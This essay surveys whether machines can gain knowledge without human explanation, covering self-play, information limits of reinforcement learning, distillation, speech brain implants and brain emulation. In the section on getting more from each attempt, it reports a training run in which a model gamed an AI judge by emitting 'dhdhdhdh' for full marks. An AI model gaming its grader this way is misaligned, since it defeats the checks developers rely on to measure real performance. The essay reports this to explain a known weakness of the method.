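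## Learning by trial and error, and copying between models

A machine that can try things and check the results may not need a person to teach it. If it can learn what an expert knows this way, nobody has to pay the expert to explain it, and the claim that collecting human knowledge limits general AI is weaker. Machines can also pass on what they have learned to other machines far more easily than people can teach each other.

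### AlphaGo Zero

In 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go without studying any human games. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had first studied games between people. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that DeepMind wanted to skip this step because human knowledge of some problems is unreliable, unavailable or too expensive.

The program started with the rules of Go and a neural network with random parameters, as Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues explain in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. For each board position, the network produced a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who would win. Before each move, a search procedure used the network to look ahead 1,600 times, which took about 0.4 seconds, and counted how often it tried each move. The counts usually favoured better moves than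 the network's probabilities did. Training then adjusted the network to bring its probabilities closer to the counts and its estimate of the winner closer to the real result. The improved network made the next search stronger, and the cycle repeated.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A person playing three games a day would need about 4,500 years to play that many. The program then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger version, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which used much the same method plus human games and hand-made features.

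Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. It predicted them better than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught program, AlphaGo Zero, was beating it within a day. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later favored previously unknown variations. It was slow to learn ladders, a pattern of capture that human beginners learn early.

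The rules of Go are short, and everything AlphaGo Zero learned about good play follows from them. Computing power can replace human knowledge of that kind, but a person or machine still has to observe facts that don't follow from any set of rules, such as which supplier delivers late.

### The Bitter Lesson and Marcus's reply

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. He says this helps at first, but then progress stalls and a general method that uses far more computing power overtakes it. The program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods won out over programs with built-in knowledge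 of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton wanted machines that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

Cyc fits his pattern well, but of his examples, only the games show machines doing without human knowledge. Speech recognition systems learned from recordings of people talking, and vision systems learned from pictures that people had taken and often labelled. In those fields, more computing power changed how people supplied their knowledge. The essay is therefore better evidence against writing rules by hand than against needing people.

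In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a different objection, that games, speech recognition and object classification are closed domains, while common sense is open-ended. A Go player always faces the same board and rules, whereas the engineers who had to fix the air filter on the damaged Apollo 13 spacecraft faced a new problem that they had to solve only once. Marcus also showed that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, failed to track simple situations. Given a prompt in which someone had left clothes at the dry cleaner's and not collected them, it placed the clothes "at my mom's house".

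GPT-2's mistakes are no guide to current models, which have learned a great deal about open-ended subjects by the general methods that Marcus doubted. However, they learned most of it from human text, so their success doesn't show that a machine could have discovered it alone. Sutton later accepted part of the distinction in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), which acknowledges that the earlier game-playing systems did not progress from closed problems with precise scores to open-ended ones.

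### Learning from answers that a program can check

Language models now learn by trial and error too. Suppose the problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or 5. The answer is 47, because 33 are divisible by 3, 20 by 5, and 6 by both. A model makes 16 attempts, writing out its reasoning each time. Four end in 47, and several others end in 53 because they count the overlap twice.

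A program compares each final answer with 47 and scores it 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. The program then subtracts the average score, 0.25, from each score, leaving +0.75 for the right attempts and −0.25 for the wrong ones. Training raises the probability of every token in the right attempts and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these numbers. The updated model then tries more problems, and over thousands of them, reasoning that tends to end in correct answers becomes more common. A person supplied the question and the number 47, but no explanation of how to count.

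The method doesn't distinguish good steps in an attempt from bad ones. If a model makes an addition error, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training strengthens the error along with everything else. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, described this on the Dwarkesh Podcast as "sucking supervision through a straw". A person who had solved the problem would review the work and decide which parts had gone well.

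### How much a pass or a fail can convey

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the podcast, worked out a limit on what such a score can convey in a post on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. If a model passes with probability p, a pass carries log₂(1/p) bits and a fail carries log₂(1/(1 − p)). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average for one attempt:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 50%, a pass-or-fail result gives an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 bit of information, the maximum. At a pass rate of 0.1%, the average is 0.001 × 9.97 + 0.999 × 0.00144 = 0.0114 bits.

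| Pass rate | Bits from a pass | Bits from a fail | Average bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.014 | 0.081 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0014 | 0.011 |

A model that passes one time in 1,000 therefore needs about 88 attempts to gain one bit. Showing it the right answer would give it ten bits at once. In practice, trial and error is even slower, because the scoring above compares attempts at the same problem. At a pass rate of 0.1%, there is a 98% chance that all 16 attempts fail, and then every score equals the average and the model learns nothing.

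Longer attempts yield even less information per token. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model gains at most about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining. In reinforcement learning (RL), a reasoning attempt of 10,000 tokens with one pass-or-fail score yields at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an attempt of a million tokens yields at most a hundredth of that. Overall, he estimates that RL provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for the same amount of computing.

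The totals are also small. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model in 10,400 steps, each with 32 problems and 16 attempts per problem. That is 5.3 million attempts, so the scores carried at most 5.3 million bits, about 0.5% of what Landauer thought an adult remembers. A person speaking at 15 bits per second could convey 5.3 million bits in 98 hours.

### Do so few bits matter?

*LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, supports the idea that reinforcement learning adds little information. It tested a method that leaves a model's parameters unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest set had 3 million. When the model learned from large sets of example answers, small sets of extra parameters ran out of capacity and did worse than training all the parameters. When it learned mathematics from pass-or-fail scores,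 even the smallest set did just as well. The researchers had expected this, because scores for 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems would provide at most 320,000 bits. The result could also mean that the model was already close to being good at these problems and needed only a small change, however many bits the scores carried.

Patel argues that because each attempt gives so few bits, reinforcement learning works only on models that are already fairly good. He assumes that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same amount of computing. Raising a model from one success in 100,000 attempts to nearly constant success would then use four fifths of the computing while the pass rate is below 10%, where each attempt gives less than half a bit. He thinks this explains why training with checked answers seems mostly to bring out abilities the model acquired in pretraining. But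 he calls the bits "very valuable" because they concern success at the task, while much of pretraining concerns details of internet text that nobody needs.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog essay that describes itself as speculative, tries to explain why reinforcement learning works so quickly when each score carries at most one bit. It often improves a language model noticeably within ten steps, while pretraining achieves almost nothing in ten steps. It also works better than training a model to predict the tokens of its own successful attempts, which should supply far more bits. The essay suggests that most of those extra bits are noise for the task, whereas all the information in a score is about whether the attempt succeeded.

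This answers the charge of inefficiency well, but it doesn't help a machine that starts with nothing. The essay agrees with Patel that a few bits are enough only when the model is already near the goal, and says they could not teach it a language from scratch. In InstructGPT, too, a small number of human judgements selected among things GPT-3 could already do. For language models, then, trial and error mostly builds on knowledge that people wrote down. That still leaves room for discovery, and Karpathy says models can find solutions that people might never have thought of.

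### Getting more from each attempt

AlphaGo Zero avoided part of the problem by playing against itself. Two equally strong players each win about half the time, so each result provided close to one bit of information, the most a win or loss can provide. The search also provided a target at every move, before the game ended. Developers of language models can get the first advantage by choosing problems that the model solves about half the time and making them harder as it improves.

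Developers can also give partial credit. Ord notes that a 32-bit score could in theory carry 32 bits of information, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Another option is to grade each step of the reasoning. This would take a person much more time, so developers have tried using language models as judges.

Karpathy describes a training run in which such a judge failed. The scores suddenly jumped to almost perfect because the model's solutions began sensibly and then turned into "dhdhdhdh", a string to which the judge gave full marks. Developers can add that string to the judge's training as an example of a bad answer, but a judge with billions of parameters has many other weaknesses, and the model tends to find them during long training. Karpathy thought such a judge might be safe for 10 or 20 training steps, but not for hundreds.

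People learn from more than the final result of an experience. Patel gives the example of an entrepreneur whose company fails after years of work. She has learned far more than the one bit of information that it failed, because she watched customers, staff and suppliers throughout. Silver and Sutton propose that machines similarly learn to predict the results of their actions, which would give them something to learn from at every step.

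### Mathematics and code

Trial and error has worked best where a program can easily check the result. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which writes formal proofs, started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians. According to Silver and Sutton, it then generated 100 million more using proof-checking software. In 2024 it became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students.

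In programming, software tests serve the same purpose as a proof checker. By October 2025, Ord counted challenging software engineering and Olympiad mathematics among the successes of reinforcement learning. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that these successes had continued to grow by July 2026, and describes models going from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in a few hundred to a few thousand steps.

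Tests cover only part of what makes a program good. Patel asks how models can be world-class at coding competitions and still fill a large project with foreseeable bugs and code that will be hard to maintain. One likely reason is that a program can pass every test and still be hard to change later, a flaw that an experienced programmer would object to but the tests don't measure.

### Work that nobody can check cheaply

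Silver and Sutton want to extend learning by experience well beyond mathematics and code. They say that AI developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. They also argue that human judges limit what a machine can learn, because it can't learn a better strategy if the judges don't recognise it as better. They would instead score the machine by what happens in the world. A fitness adviser's score could depend on the user's heart rate and sleep, a language tutor's on exam results, and a materials designer's on the measured strength of a sample. Silver has since left Google DeepMind to found an AI company, Ineffable Intelligence, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*.

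A heart monitor can record an outcome without anyone explaining it, so this proposal wouldn't be limited by how slowly people talk. But many outcomes take a long time. Ord quotes the writer Steve Newman, who points out that a system learning to manage month-long projects might gain one bit of information a month. A company could run thousands of projects at once, but each would need real customers and money. AlphaGo Zero could lose millions of games to itself without consequences for anyone, but a hospital can't try 16 treatments on the same patient and train the system to favor the ones that work.

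Developers could avoid these difficulties if skills learned on checkable problems carried over to other work. Ord hypothesizes that they carry over poorly. DeepMind had hoped that a system trained on one Atari video game would learn others more easily, but training on one game usually made it worse at learning another. Those systems were not pretrained, so language models may behave differently. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* likewise says that training on one kind of task has little effect on performance at other kinds, or slightly worsens it, but gives no measurements.

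We can't tell from the rise in scores on GDPval, a test that covers many occupations besides programming, how much skill carried over from mathematics and code, because developers were also buying training tasks from experts in those other fields. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, thinks recent progress has come more from wider and better data than from models learning more from each example. If so, developers will have to keep adding human material for each new kind of work.

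### Copying and distillation

However a model learned a skill, making an exact copy of the model's files costs very little. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Storing another copy costs $60 at the disk price AI Impacts used, $30 a terabyte. The small add-ons that Thinking Machines Lab tested are even easier to move. One with 3 million parameters takes up about 6 megabytes, and a single server can hold many add-ons and switch between them. But an add-on works only with the model it was trained for.

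Distillation can pass a skill from one model to another. In its simplest form, a strong teacher model writes solutions, and a student model learns to predict them token by token. Like the towel-folding robot, a student trained this way may not be able to recover from its own mistakes.

In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an answer and the teacher model grades every token of it. If the student gave a token a probability of 1/2 and the teacher would have given it 1/32, the penalty is log₂(1/2) − log₂(1/32), or 4 bits. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The answer is zero, because the ice cubes melt, but the student treats the question as plain arithmetic. The teacher penalises the words that begin each mistaken line of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that follows from what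 the student had already written.

The developers of Alibaba's Qwen3 models compared reinforcement learning with on-policy distillation on problems from the AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Their student model started at 55.0%. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, reinforcement learning would cost about $36,000 and distillation about $3,600, excluding the cost of training the teacher.

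Thinking Machines Lab repeated the experiment with its own software and raised a student from 60% to 70% with roughly 9 to 30 times less computing than further training on the teacher's solutions would have needed. The ratio is approximate because the lab extrapolated how much computing the further training would take. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts this as independent confirmation that the method is efficient. But Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, in *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, say it is still unclear when grading every token helps a student and when it hurts.

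Distillation loses some of the teacher model's knowledge. A small student model can't store all the facts in a large teacher, and it can learn the teacher's confident style without its accuracy. The student also needs some knowledge of the subject first. If it has never been trained on a company's internal documents, its own attempts will hardly ever contain the right names for the teacher to reward.

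### Paying for each piece of knowledge once

Because a model can be copied, the cost of collecting knowledge grows with the number of different things to know, not with the number of machines that use them. An expert who dictated a billion bits at $100 an hour would cost $1.85 million. If 100,000 copies of a model used that knowledge, the cost would be $18.50 per copy.

Several companies might each pay for the same knowledge because they keep their data and models to themselves. Even if ten of them each hired an expert in the same job, the total would be only $18.5 million. Distillation can reduce this duplication, since it works between models from different developers. Two of Alibaba's older Qwen2.5 models reached 55.5% and 69.7% on the same contest problems after training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's R1.

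Copying saves much less on knowledge that differs from place to place. Suppose each of those 100,000 copies works in a different workplace, where someone has to spend 40 hours explaining the suppliers, equipment and regular customers. At $100 an hour, this comes to $400 million, over 200 times the cost of the expert.

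## Reading signals from the living brain

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands, words or sound. Surgeons have implanted these devices in people with paralysis to help the patients use a computer or speak again. Because the signals come straight from the brain, some people hope implants could eventually convey what a person knows faster than talking or typing does.

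### From neurons to a sentence

*A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (Willett, Kunz and colleagues, 2023) describes an implant in a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. She could still make sounds, but nobody could understand her words. The implant's decoder, a program that maps brain signals to words, used two arrays of 64 electrodes. Each array was 3.2 millimetres square and sat in a region that controls the lips, tongue, jaw and larynx.

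Suppose she tries to say "he looks pale". As she attempts the "p", neurons that help close the lips still fire, even though her muscles can't produce a clear sound. The electrodes detect the firing as small voltage spikes, which a computer counts over short intervals. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network turns the recent counts into a probability for each speech sound. It tends to confuse sounds the mouth makes in similar ways, so it might give "b" 50% and "p" 45%.

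A language model then weighs these probabilities against what people usually say. If "pale" follows "he looks" once in 500 times and "bale" once in a million, the scores are

pale: 0.45 × 1/500 = 0.0009
bale: 0.50 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.0000005

and "pale" wins easily. The numbers are invented, and the real program compares whole sentences, but it combines the two sources of evidence in this way.

In the trial, the network got about 20% of speech sounds wrong, and the complete system got 23.8% of words wrong. When Willett and colleagues ran the same recordings through a better language model, word errors fell to 17.4%. The improvement came from better knowledge of English, without any more information from the brain.

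This help has a drawback for anyone collecting knowledge. A language model favours expected words, so it is most likely to replace the speaker's words when she says something unusual, such as a supplier's name or an odd symptom, and those words carry the most information. The mistakes can also be hard to spot. A later implant produced the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", which its user rated as mostly correct.

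### How much training a decoder needs

The decoder has to learn each user's signals. Usually, a screen shows a sentence, the user tries to say it, and the training program adjusts the network to produce the right sounds. The woman in Willett and colleagues' trial attempted 10,850 sentences over 16.8 hours of recording. A second implant announced in 2023 by Sean Metzger and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, needed 17.7 hours.

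In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, Card, Wairagkar and colleagues (2024) greatly reduced this time. Their participant, a man with ALS, had 256 electrodes. After 30 minutes of training sentences, the decoder got 99.6% of words right from a vocabulary of 50. They excluded his first attempt from the results because he cried with joy when the right words appeared, and they stopped so his family could celebrate. With another 1.4 hours of training, the decoder reached 90.2% on a vocabulary of 125,000 words, and it passed 97% within 16 hours of use.

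Neural signals drift from day to day, so a decoder also needs updating. The same man later took the system home, where it retrained itself in the background as he used it. In *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026) report that he used it for more than 3,800 hours with no researcher present and kept a full-time job. His carers still needed about 20 minutes a day to connect the equipment.

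### Speed and accuracy

Companies have since begun their own trials. On 28 October 2026 Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, announced preliminary results for one participant with ALS. El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026) contrasts these results with the peer-reviewed papers of academic groups. The participant reached the reported speed in the first week, according to *«Телепатия»* (2026). In September, Paradromics (2026) said that its first participant had chosen her own words and talked to her grandchildren by phone, but its announcement did not include a speed or an overall error rate.

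In *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) had participants imagine saying a sentence without trying to move their mouths.

| Implant | Year | People | Words a minute | Words wrong | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willett and colleagues | 2023 | 1 | 62 | 23.8% | 125,000 |
| Metzger and colleagues | 2023 | 1 | 78 | 25.5% | 1,024 |
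| Card and colleagues | 2024 | 1 | 31.6 | 2.5% | 125,000 |
| Kunz and colleagues, inner speech | 2025 | 3 | no figure | 14–33% | 50 |
| Kunz and colleagues, inner speech | 2025 | 2 | no figure | 26–54% | 125,000 |
| Card and colleagues, speaking with voice | 2026 | 1 | 30.6 | under 1% | 125,000 |
| Card and colleagues, mouthing silently | 2026 | 1 | 49.7 | 3.5% | 125,000 |
| Neuralink | 2026 | 1 | 75 | 5.8% | 125,000 |
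| Paradromics | 2026 | 1 | no figure | no figure | no figure |

The table covers only six people, because some took part in several studies. The man who used Card and colleagues' system at home accounts for three rows and is also in both groups that tested inner speech. Surgeons can't place electrodes in exactly the same spot in every brain, and diseases affect people differently, so the next user may do better or worse.

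Most of these scores also come from copying sentences off a screen. In everyday use at home, the man averaged 56 words a minute. He marked 53% of his sentences as correct straight away, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly correct. These ratings are strict, since he counted "cat" for "cats" as an error and sometimes ran many sentences together.

Even the slower devices are a big improvement for their users. Before the implant, this man could convey about seven correct words a minute by speaking to people who were used to his speech, and about six with a head-controlled mouse.

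Text also loses the tone of a remark, but some newer systems recover part of it. *Encoding of speech modes and loudness in ventral precentral gyrus* (2026) reports that a decoder could tell with 94% accuracy whether the same man meant a word to be loud, and printed the loud words in capitals. *Full‐Stack Architectures for Intelligent Brain‐Computer Interfaces* (2026) reports that another decoder uses his implanted electrodes to produce a voice directly, with his intended pace and intonation, and responds in under 10 milliseconds.

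### What inner speech reveals

Kunz and colleagues had four people say, mouth, imagine, hear or read the same seven words. In the parts of the speech area that responded most, each word produced a similar pattern of firing in all five conditions, though the pattern was weaker for imagined words. This overlap explains why a decoder trained on attempted speech can sometimes pick up words that its user only meant to think. A separate component of the signal showed whether the person was trying to move.

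They then looked for inner speech that people produced without being asked. One woman memorised three arrows, such as up, right, up, and moved a joystick in those directions. While she waited to move, activity in her speech area revealed which arrows she had seen, presumably because she was repeating the directions to herself. When she saw a single arrow, or a drawing of lines to copy, the decoder did no better than chance. In another test, two people counted coloured shapes on a screen, and the numbers the decoder produced tended to rise as they counted.

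The results were much poorer for freer thought. The decoder produced more words when the researchers asked people to think about, for example, a favourite film quote than when they asked people to clear their minds, but the output was mostly gibberish. Nobody in the study could produce complete, intelligible sentences by thinking freely.

### What a bit rate measures

Companies often compare implants by their information transfer rate, the number of bits per second that a user can send. The standard formula assumes that the user picks from N equally likely options, that the device chooses the right one with probability P, and that its errors are spread evenly over the others. Each choice then conveys

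B = log₂N + P log₂P + (1 − P) log₂[(1 − P) ÷ (N − 1)]

bits, and multiplying B by the number of choices per second gives the rate.

*Generalizable spelling using a speech neuroprosthesis* (2022) provides numbers for an example. A paralysed participant spelled sentences by silently attempting a code word for each letter, such as "alpha" for A. The device produced 29.4 characters a minute and got 6.13% of them wrong. With 26 letters, N is 26 and P is 0.9387, so

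B = 4.70 − 0.09 − 0.53 = 4.08 bits per letter.

At 0.49 letters per second, the rate is 2.0 bits per second.

That figure overstates how much the participant communicated, because letters in English aren't equally likely and a language model helped the device guess them. By Shannon's estimate of one bit per character, the participant conveyed about half a bit per second.

The choice of method matters even more for whole words. If we treat each word in Neuralink's result as a choice from 125,000 equally likely words, the formula gives about 20 bits per second. If we instead count six characters per word at one bit each and ignore errors, we get 7.5 bits per second.

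Neuralink's best-known figures come from a different task, in which a user moves a cursor to a highlighted square on a grid. On a grid of 900 squares, hitting the correct one every second would score nearly 10 bits per second. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) relays the company's claim that people without paralysis average 8 to 10 with a mouse and that one participant exceeded 10 in his first week. Card and colleagues' participant scored 2.9 on a grid task, with electrodes placed to record speech instead of hand movements. The computer tells the user which square to hit, so the user adds no knowledge, and the score measures how reliably the implant transmits the choice.

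A device can also score well by recording a long stretch of brain activity before working out what the user meant. Paradromics, which sells its own technology partly on its data rate, points out that this delay would be unacceptable in conversation. Bit rates are therefore useful for comparing devices on the same task with the same delay, but a cursor implant that scores 10 doesn't necessarily convey more of what its user knows than a speech implant that scores 7.5.

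### Recording without surgery

Scanners outside the head avoid the risks of surgery but pick up a blurred or delayed signal. In 2023 Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin decoded language with functional MRI (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen. Three people each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner. Blood oxygen takes about ten seconds to rise and fall after neurons fire, and a storyteller can say more than 20 words in that time, so the researchers couldn't decode the words one at a time.

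Their program instead used a language model to generate possible continuations of the text. A second model predicted the brain response to each one, and the program kept those whose predicted responses best matched the scan. When the storyteller said she didn't have her driver's licence yet, the program produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The output often kept the gist, but over 90% of the words were wrong by the measure used for speech implants. The method also worked to some extent when people silently told themselves a story or watched a film without words.

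In 2025 Tang and Huth reduced the time a new person must spend training the decoder to about an hour, by matching the person's brain responses to those of people it had already been trained on. The new person could watch silent films during that hour, which suggests the decoder was using meanings as well as the sounds of words.

Researchers at Meta decoded typing in 2025 using magnetoencephalography, which measures the weak magnetic fields that active neurons produce. Their volunteers typed sentences they had just memorised. The decoder got 32% of characters wrong on average, and 19% for the best volunteers. The magnetic scanner needs a shielded room. Electrodes on the scalp are far cheaper and more portable, but with them the decoder got 67% wrong. The keyboard was a much better source of the text than either method, so the experiment matters mainly as a step towards helping people who can't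 type.

Surgery still makes a large difference. A newer implant decodes the finger movements that paralysed people attempt when they imagine typing on an ordinary keyboard. One of its two users reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of words wrong, after calibrating the device with as few as 30 sentences (Mass General Brigham's *brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*). With many non-surgical systems, the user still has to pick one option at a time. In *The ASME-speller* (2026), ten healthy volunteers chose among 30 options by focusing on particular sounds, and the system performed about as well as earlier ones of its kind.

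### Would an implant be faster than talking?

Musk expects that the "output bandwidth" of Neuralink's implant "will vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". At present, it would not help people without paralysis communicate faster, because they talk at around 160 words a minute, more than twice the company's best result of 75. At that rate, dictating Landauer's billion bits would take about 37,000 hours, twice as long as in the reconstruction of Mahoney's estimate.

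The man who used his implant at home produced 1.96 million words in almost two years. At six bits each, that is about 12 million bits, or 1.2% of Landauer's estimate. The total was low mainly because he spent most of the 3,800 hours listening, using his computer or doing something else, rather than because of poor decoding. At 56 words a minute, those words would take him only about 580 hours.

Better decoders will probably bring speech implants up to normal talking speed. Neuralink is aiming for 140 words a minute, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). Decoding inner speech could help because the user doesn't have to control her breathing or move weak muscles. But all the devices in the table decode words that a person intends to say or imagines saying, so they can't run faster than she forms them. To go ten times faster than speech, she would have to form about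 27 words every second. If the estimate that deliberate thought runs at about ten bits per second is right, that limit applies with or without an implant.

Shulman (2023), in *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’*, makes a similar point about using implants to keep up with advanced AI. He thinks human thinking speed is a bigger limit than communication bandwidth, and that an AI system trying to help would understand people well from speech alone.

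A decoder might detect a sentence before the user starts to say it. This would reduce the delay, but it wouldn't raise the number of sentences she can produce in an hour. It also wouldn't reach things she knows but isn't thinking about. A nurse's knowledge of drug doses is stored largely in the strengths of her synapses, while electrodes record firing, so there may be nothing in the signal to decode unless something prompts her to use that knowledge. No one has yet read out knowledge that a person wasn't using at the time. The woman with the arrows comes closest to an exception, but she was holding three directions in mind.

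### The case for richer signals

An optimist could reply that current implants record from only a few hundred places in a brain with tens of billions of neurons, and that nearly all of those places are in areas that control movement. Willett and colleagues found that each doubling of the number of electrodes multiplied the word error rate by 0.57. If that trend continued, going from 128 electrodes to 1,024 would reduce the error rate from 24% to about 4%. With millions of electrodes across many regions, a neural network might learn to decode a mental image or a half-formed plan, either of which can take far longer to describe than to think of.

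In 2025 the Japanese researcher Tomoyasu Horikawa used fMRI to generate written descriptions of short videos that people were watching or recalling. For videos they were watching, the descriptions were accurate enough to pick out the right one from 100 about half the time. The method didn't depend on the brain's language areas, so it wasn't just detecting words that people were saying to themselves. This is some evidence that a decoder can reach what people have in mind without their first putting it into words.

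However, choosing correctly among 100 videos conveys fewer than seven bits of information, and the people had a particular video in mind. To collect expertise this way, researchers would need electrodes in the regions that represent it, in healthy people whom few surgeons would operate on. They would also need a way to train the decoder, because they know the right answer when a user attempts a sentence shown on a screen, but not when the user has a hunch and can't describe it.

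One way around this is to record experts while they work. A nurse could look at thousands of patients while a device recorded her brain activity, and a decoder could learn which patterns tended to come before a patient got worse. It might then detect her worry even when she had dismissed it or felt unsure. This would capture tacit knowledge, but each patient would yield little information, and she could provide much of it by pressing a button whenever she felt worried. The decoder would still receive her conclusion without the details that led to it, much as CONCERN does. To recover those details, it would need recordings of how her brain responded to the patient's colour, breathing and movements, and a model that could connect them.

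The difference between accuracy and speed also weakens the argument about electrodes. More electrodes have so far meant fewer errors in decoding what someone intends to say. It is not yet known whether they also reveal much more than the person intends to say, and extrapolating the trend in word errors can't answer that question.

### Brain recordings as training data

Researchers have also used brain recordings to train AI models directly, without first turning them into words. The idea is that a person's brain responds in similar ways to things she treats as similar, and that a model might benefit from organising its own representations along the same lines. A typical method adds a term to the model's loss:

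total loss = error on the task + w × error in matching the brain

The weight w sets how much the brain data counts. The training program calculates the second error by comparing the recorded brain activity with a prediction made from the model's internal activity. It then adjusts the model's parameters to bring the prediction closer to the recording.

In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues did something similar with mice. They showed the animals natural images, recorded the responses of thousands of neurons in the visual cortex, and trained an image classifier to treat two images as similar if they evoked similar responses. The classifier did substantially better than an ordinary one on noisy images and was harder to fool with deliberately altered ones, but it did no better on clean images.

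The gains for language have been less clear. Also in 2019, Dan Schwartz, Mariya Toneva and Leila Wehbe fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to predict the brain activity of people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book. BERT got better at this but performed about the same as before on standard language tests. In 2024, Omer Moussa, Dietrich Klakow and Toneva fine-tuned speech models on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories. These models improved consistently on a range of speech tasks, perhaps because speech models rely heavily on sound and had more to learn about meaning.

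None of these experiments transferred facts or a professional skill from someone's brain. They gave the models a hint about which things belong together, and large models can learn much of that from text and images. Brain data is also expensive. Assuming an hour in a scanner costs $500, the same money would pay an average AI trainer for 16 hours. To justify the expense, the recordings would have to contain something the trainer couldn't say or write, and the experiments so far don't show that they do.

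### Privacy

A device that decodes attempted speech can leak private thoughts, because inner speech uses much of the same neural code. Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. In the first, they trained a decoder to treat imagined sentences as silence. This worked well on recorded data, but they hadn't yet tried it in live use. In the second, an inner-speech decoder stayed locked until the user imagined a keyword. In one participant, the device detected the keyword with 98.75% accuracy.

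A user may also want to keep what she chooses to say private. The participant in Card and colleagues' study could turn on a mode that stopped the system from storing his data. This matters when a device learns from daily conversations with family and coworkers. Neuralink has connected its speech app to phone calls and to Grok, the chatbot from another of Musk's companies, so brain signals and the words decoded from them may pass through several products.

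The law and company policies may offer little protection. *Neuralink впервые показала, как мысленная речь превращается в слова* (2026) reports that an Australian human rights body found that 24 of the 30 consumer neurotechnology companies it examined could sell users' data. Neuralink wasn't among them, and the implants in its trials still require deliberate mental effort from the user.

The main protection against unwanted decoding with brain scanners has been that it requires the person's cooperation. Tang and colleagues' participants could defeat the decoder by naming animals or silently telling themselves a different story, and a decoder trained on one person worked poorly on another. Later work by Tang and Huth made decoders transfer better between people, but a person still has to lie still in a scanner for about an hour.

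Recordings can also outlast the safeguards of the device that made them. Kunz and colleagues didn't publish the sentences their decoder produced during free thought, because they couldn't tell whether the sentences reflected what the participants were thinking. But they published the neural data needed to reproduce their findings, as is good scientific practice. A better decoder might extract more from that data than anyone could when the participants consented.

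## Scanning the structure of the brain

An implant can't read knowledge that a person isn't thinking about. Some researchers hope to recover it by preserving the person's brain after death, mapping its neurons and synapses, and simulating the brain on a computer. The map is called a connectome, and a simulation detailed enough to behave as that particular brain would is called a whole-brain emulation.

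An emulation would copy explicit and tacit knowledge together. Whatever in a nurse's brain makes her worry about a patient would be in the program too, so nobody would have to interview her or work out which signs cause the worry.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out this route in a 2008 roadmap, when it was largely theoretical. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) reviews the progress since then and keeps the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches what a brain does, while an emulation does so by reproducing the causes inside the brain. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It can imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation would remember the event or admit that it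 couldn't. Even a million-word diary contains about 6 million bits, or 0.6% of Landauer's estimate.

### From tissue to wiring diagram

The first step is to fix the tissue with chemicals that hold its structure in place. The chemicals have to reach every part before it decays, which is harder in a large brain than in a small sample. According to *BRAINCELL modelling platform for stochastic nanoscale organisation and dynamic extracellular signalling*, the standard way of fixing tissue reportedly distorts the finest structures, particularly the spaces between cells and the thin branches of support cells called astrocytes. Nobody knows how much of a person's knowledge depends on these details.

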